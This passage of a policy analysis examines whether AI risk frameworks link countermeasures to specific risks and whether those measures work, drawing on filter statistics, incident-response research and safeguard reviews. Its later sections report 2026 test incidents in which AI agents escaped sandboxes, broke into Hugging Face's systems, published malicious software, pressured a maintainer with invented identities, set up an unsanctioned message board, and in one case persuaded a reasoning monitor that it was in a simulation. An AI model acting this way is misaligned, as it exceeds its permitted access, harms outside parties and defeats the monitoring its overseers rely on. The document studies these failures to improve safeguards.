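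Hung and colleagues point out that detailed rules make enforcement predictable, but that overly specific standards may promote the wrong mitigation. If a law named watermarks as the countermeasure for fake videos, companies would have no legal reason to do more than add them, even after forgers had learned to remove them.

The opposing argument is that nobody can judge whether a measure is adequate without knowing what it is for. Saeri and colleagues note that an organisation worried about misinformation probably needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities. They also fear that organisations could call almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk "risk management". They cite an earlier survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

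Hung and colleagues describe general countermeasures in federal documents. Some documents tell agencies to draw up a plan for monitoring security flaws but set no criteria for assessing them. Others call for departments to coordinate without specifying what each should do. An agency could comply with either instruction without making its systems any less vulnerable.

An invented example shows what a missing link can hide. A framework tells developers to "filter harmful output", and a company tests its filter with 1,000 harmful requests:

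| Kind of request | Number | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene content | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Personal data | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Weapons instructions | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 976 | 97.6% |

When the framework doesn't state which risk the filter addresses, the company can report that its filter works 97.6% of the time. If the framework linked the filter to each of the three risks, the company would still need only one filter, but it would have to report three results, and the last would be alarming.

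The argument for shared safeguards can be reconciled with the argument for linking measures to risks, since sharing reduces the number of measures and links let people check them. A framework can list one measure under ten risks, as long as it states what the measure has to achieve for each. NIST tags most of its actions with more than one risk, but it doesn't set a target for each risk.

General measures are useful for risks that nobody has foreseen. For example, a regulator might first learn that AI agents are fixing prices from a mandatory incident report. Once a framework lists a risk, however, a general measure is a poor substitute for a specific countermeasure, because the drafters know enough to set out a response.

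A framework may reasonably list some risks without a measure, because the harm is small, another law deals with it, or nobody knows what would help. Drafters could note this briefly, for example by writing "no measure here; see the labour ministry's retraining programme" next to job losses. Companies would then know that the drafters had considered the risk, and the public would know which ministry to ask. If the entry is blank, readers have to guess whether the drafters decided against a measure or forgot.

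If every risk had to be linked to a countermeasure, drafters could fill the gaps with poor matches. For example, the first edition of China's framework lists the tracing of weapons manufacture as a countermeasure to wrong medical diagnoses. Writing "none" would have been more useful to a hospital. Drafters are more likely to do that if nobody judges a framework's quality by the number of rows filled.

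## Whether the listed countermeasures work

A framework could name a countermeasure for every risk and still fail to protect anyone. Suppose a hospital uses AI to suggest drug doses and requires a nurse to approve each one. To work, the rule has to address the cause of the errors. A nurse can catch a dose that is ten times too high, but probably not one that the system calculated from an outdated weight in the patient's record. Nurses also have to apply the rule, and on a busy night shift they may approve doses without reading them. Finally, the rule has to reduce harm, so that fewer patients receive a wrong dose than would have without it.

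A framework's text can help readers judge whether a measure acts on the cause of a risk, but not whether a company applies it, and a company can fail to apply a measure for a long time before outsiders find out. In May 2025, Anthropic began to release models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026.

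### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What Works?* examines how organisations respond to AI incidents. It draws on 9,705 news articles from three collections: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which records controversies over AI and automation. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the responses described in each article, and it found some in about 6,900 articles, or 71%.

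The model then sorted the responses into draft categories. The researchers compared these categories by hand with the MIT taxonomy, which was based on frameworks rather than incidents, and created four new categories for responses that did not fit.

| New category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Removing a feature, or pausing a system's use | Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a dispute over a refund |
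| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, investigations, fines, new laws | Two lawyers had to pay $5,000 for six invented citations |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, sanctions, limits on sales | A company voluntarily stops selling a product |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility or denying harm | A company refuses to remove content and restates its policy |

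They also added incident investigation, and training and support, as subcategories of existing categories. Training and support includes retraining for workers.

In the last step, GPT-5-mini gave each text up to five labels from the extended taxonomy. Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 belong to the new subcategories and 14,365 to the old ones. The researchers call this a 67% expansion. That figure is the ratio of new labels to old ones, and it doesn't measure how well the countermeasures worked. They checked 300 texts by hand and found that different prompts changed the share of each category by only 1% to 3%. The labelling is therefore fairly stable, although a model can make the same mistake every time.

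The study is good evidence that frameworks omit much of what happens after a failure. Two fifths of the labels concern responses such as withdrawing a product, going to court or denying responsibility. A drafter could use this to add a practical measure, such as a rule on who may take a faulty chatbot offline.

But the study can't show which responses reduced harm. One example is an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. The responses extracted from it include the removal of more than 50 channels and YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content. To judge the effect of either, the researchers would need to know how many such videos children saw before and after. They also count denial as a mitigation, although they acknowledge that it serves to limit liability rather than harm. And because the data consist of reported incidents, they usually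 don't include cases where a safeguard prevented an incident.

Newer entries in the source data have the same problem. The AI-generated summary of OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols and organisational changes as Anthropic's response. Readers would need later test results to know whether the changes worked.

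### Evidence on the main safeguards

Bengio and colleagues review research on individual safeguards. They consider most of them useful and none of them reliable in every setting.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful training data | Can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject | Filtering errors and high cost; seems less effective against narrow behaviours |
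| Training against known attacks | Makes misuse harder | Attackers keep finding new methods |
| "Unlearning" of dangerous knowledge | Targets specific abilities | Often not robust; can damage other abilities |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Very effective against accidents and misuse | Vulnerable to some attacks; needs extra computing power |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Helps people find flaws in it | Models can learn to write misleading reasoning |
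| Human oversight | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People trust the system too much or cannot keep up |
| Sandboxing | Limits the harm an agent can do | Unsuitable for tasks that require direct action in the outside world |
| Watermarks | Make AI content easier to detect | People can forge or remove them |

Few figures support these judgements. Bengio and colleagues cite one project in which volunteers and others collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also chart the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The rate within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts it at about 50%.

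An attack success rate for ten attempts can be hard to interpret. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% rate within ten attempts would mean about 7% for a single attempt and 97% within fifty. A company could then truthfully report that its model resists 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried fifty times would almost always succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures. The figures in the chart also come from the developers themselves.

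Developers are adopting defence-in-depth, the use of several layers of safeguards, according to a November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of these requests get past both, but if both miss the same ones, 10% do.

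Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, partly because developers differ widely in what they disclose. They considered it too early to assess the effects of the EU, South Korean and Californian rules. They also cited a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### The test incidents of 2026

Frameworks commonly list isolation, monitoring and human approval as countermeasures to loss of control. China's third edition, for instance, names all three for agents. Several incidents in 2026 offer evidence on whether these countermeasures work. They happened during cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reduced other safeguards to find out what the models could do.

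| Tester | Isolation | Monitoring | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In place and tested, but did not hold | Monitors of the models' reasoning existed but did not run on these tests | Staff noticed warning signs in May, but the response was inadequate |
| Anthropic | Assumed, but missing because of a misconfiguration | Mostly automated reviews of a sample of records afterwards | Too little review of records by Anthropic and its partner |
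| AISI | Held for AISI's own systems; internet access open on purpose | A general security alert, after agents had already acted | An outside programmer rejected malicious code |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the company's isolation in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI had validated the isolation, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant that finding was, and the tests resumed. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

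METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published their own analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The early warnings and the detection fall outside that week, so the account of how monitoring and escalation failed comes mainly from OpenAI.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In one, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software to a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it before the library's security removed it about an hour later. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access,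 but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases of similar severity.

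AISI's *Incident Report* covers one challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm.

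Human approval worked in this case only because someone outside the test was careful. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

China's cyberspace regulator has cited such incidents as evidence of models losing control, according to Global Times. The incidents are only a partial test of that risk, because staff could still stop the models once they noticed, so they are also a better test of isolation and early detection than of emergency shutdown.

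### Would other safeguards have helped?

Both companies later checked how well safeguards that were not running at the time would have worked. OpenAI concluded that the monitors it now uses on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found in a new evaluation that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

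Anthropic tested four safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Catch the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers used with the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
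| New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because both companies already knew what to look for. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation. A fairer test would use incidents that the people building the monitors had never seen.

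The incident the monitor missed is the most informative result. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. The model's training and the monitor were supposed to be separate layers of protection, but they failed for the same reason. A monitor that also checked network connections would have had evidence independent of the model's account.

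### Misconfiguration as an explanation

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were instructed to break into a target and wrongly told in their prompts that everything they could reach was simulated. AISI also blames some of its own choices, including open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

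This explanation is partly right. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. And a misconfigured connection cannot explain how OpenAI's agents got past a barrier the company had tested.

Anthropic has since revised its view and now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. When it reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, but Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

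An unreleased model had seemed more reassuring because it stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued the attack in most reruns. A single good outcome is weak evidence that a model will behave safely without other protection.

Under either explanation, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have satisfied a framework entry such as "run agents in a sandbox", although one had a tested barrier and the other an open connection. AISI could have satisfied it too, since its sandbox did protect its internal systems. To distinguish these cases, the entry would have to specify what the agent must not be able to reach and how often someone has to check.

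### Requiring proof that a measure works

Some frameworks call for checks on whether countermeasures work, including Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the EU's code of practice and, as a suggestion, NIST's profile. All three largely let the company decide what counts as good enough.

Bengio and colleagues report that companies' own frameworks for frontier models commonly require another assessment after the developer has added safeguards. This can be an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, and it often draws on red-team attacks. Unlike a list of safeguards, such an assessment addresses whether the safeguards work, but there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow these frameworks.

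The most detailed instructions for testing isolation appear in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

1. Run the test in a sandbox without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
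2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and end the run if it exceeds its limits.

Using the same model to test the sandbox makes sense because a barrier that stops a weaker model may not stop a stronger one. Phrasing limits as instructions addresses one of Anthropic's own mistakes. If someone leaves a connection open, the statement "you have no internet access" becomes false, and the model may conclude that everything it finds is simulated. The instruction "Do not use the internet" avoids this problem because it remains valid even when the connection is open.

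The third practice addresses a cause that isolation does not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Removing impossible tasks would have reduced the pressure to look for forbidden solutions, though people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise such tasks and stop or ask for clarification.

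OpenAI has also set a time limit for human intervention. After one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could test this by triggering an alert and timing the response, which would be much harder with a rule that required only "appropriate human oversight".

These are the companies' own rules, and outsiders have limited means of checking them. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. This access is broader than the one-week period in OpenAI's case, but it is for investigating past failures and does not create a continuing duty to prove that safeguards work.

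Proof that a countermeasure is adequate can go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as newer models became more capable. A framework that requires a test of adequacy should therefore require a new test whenever the model changes substantially, even if the safeguard stays the same.
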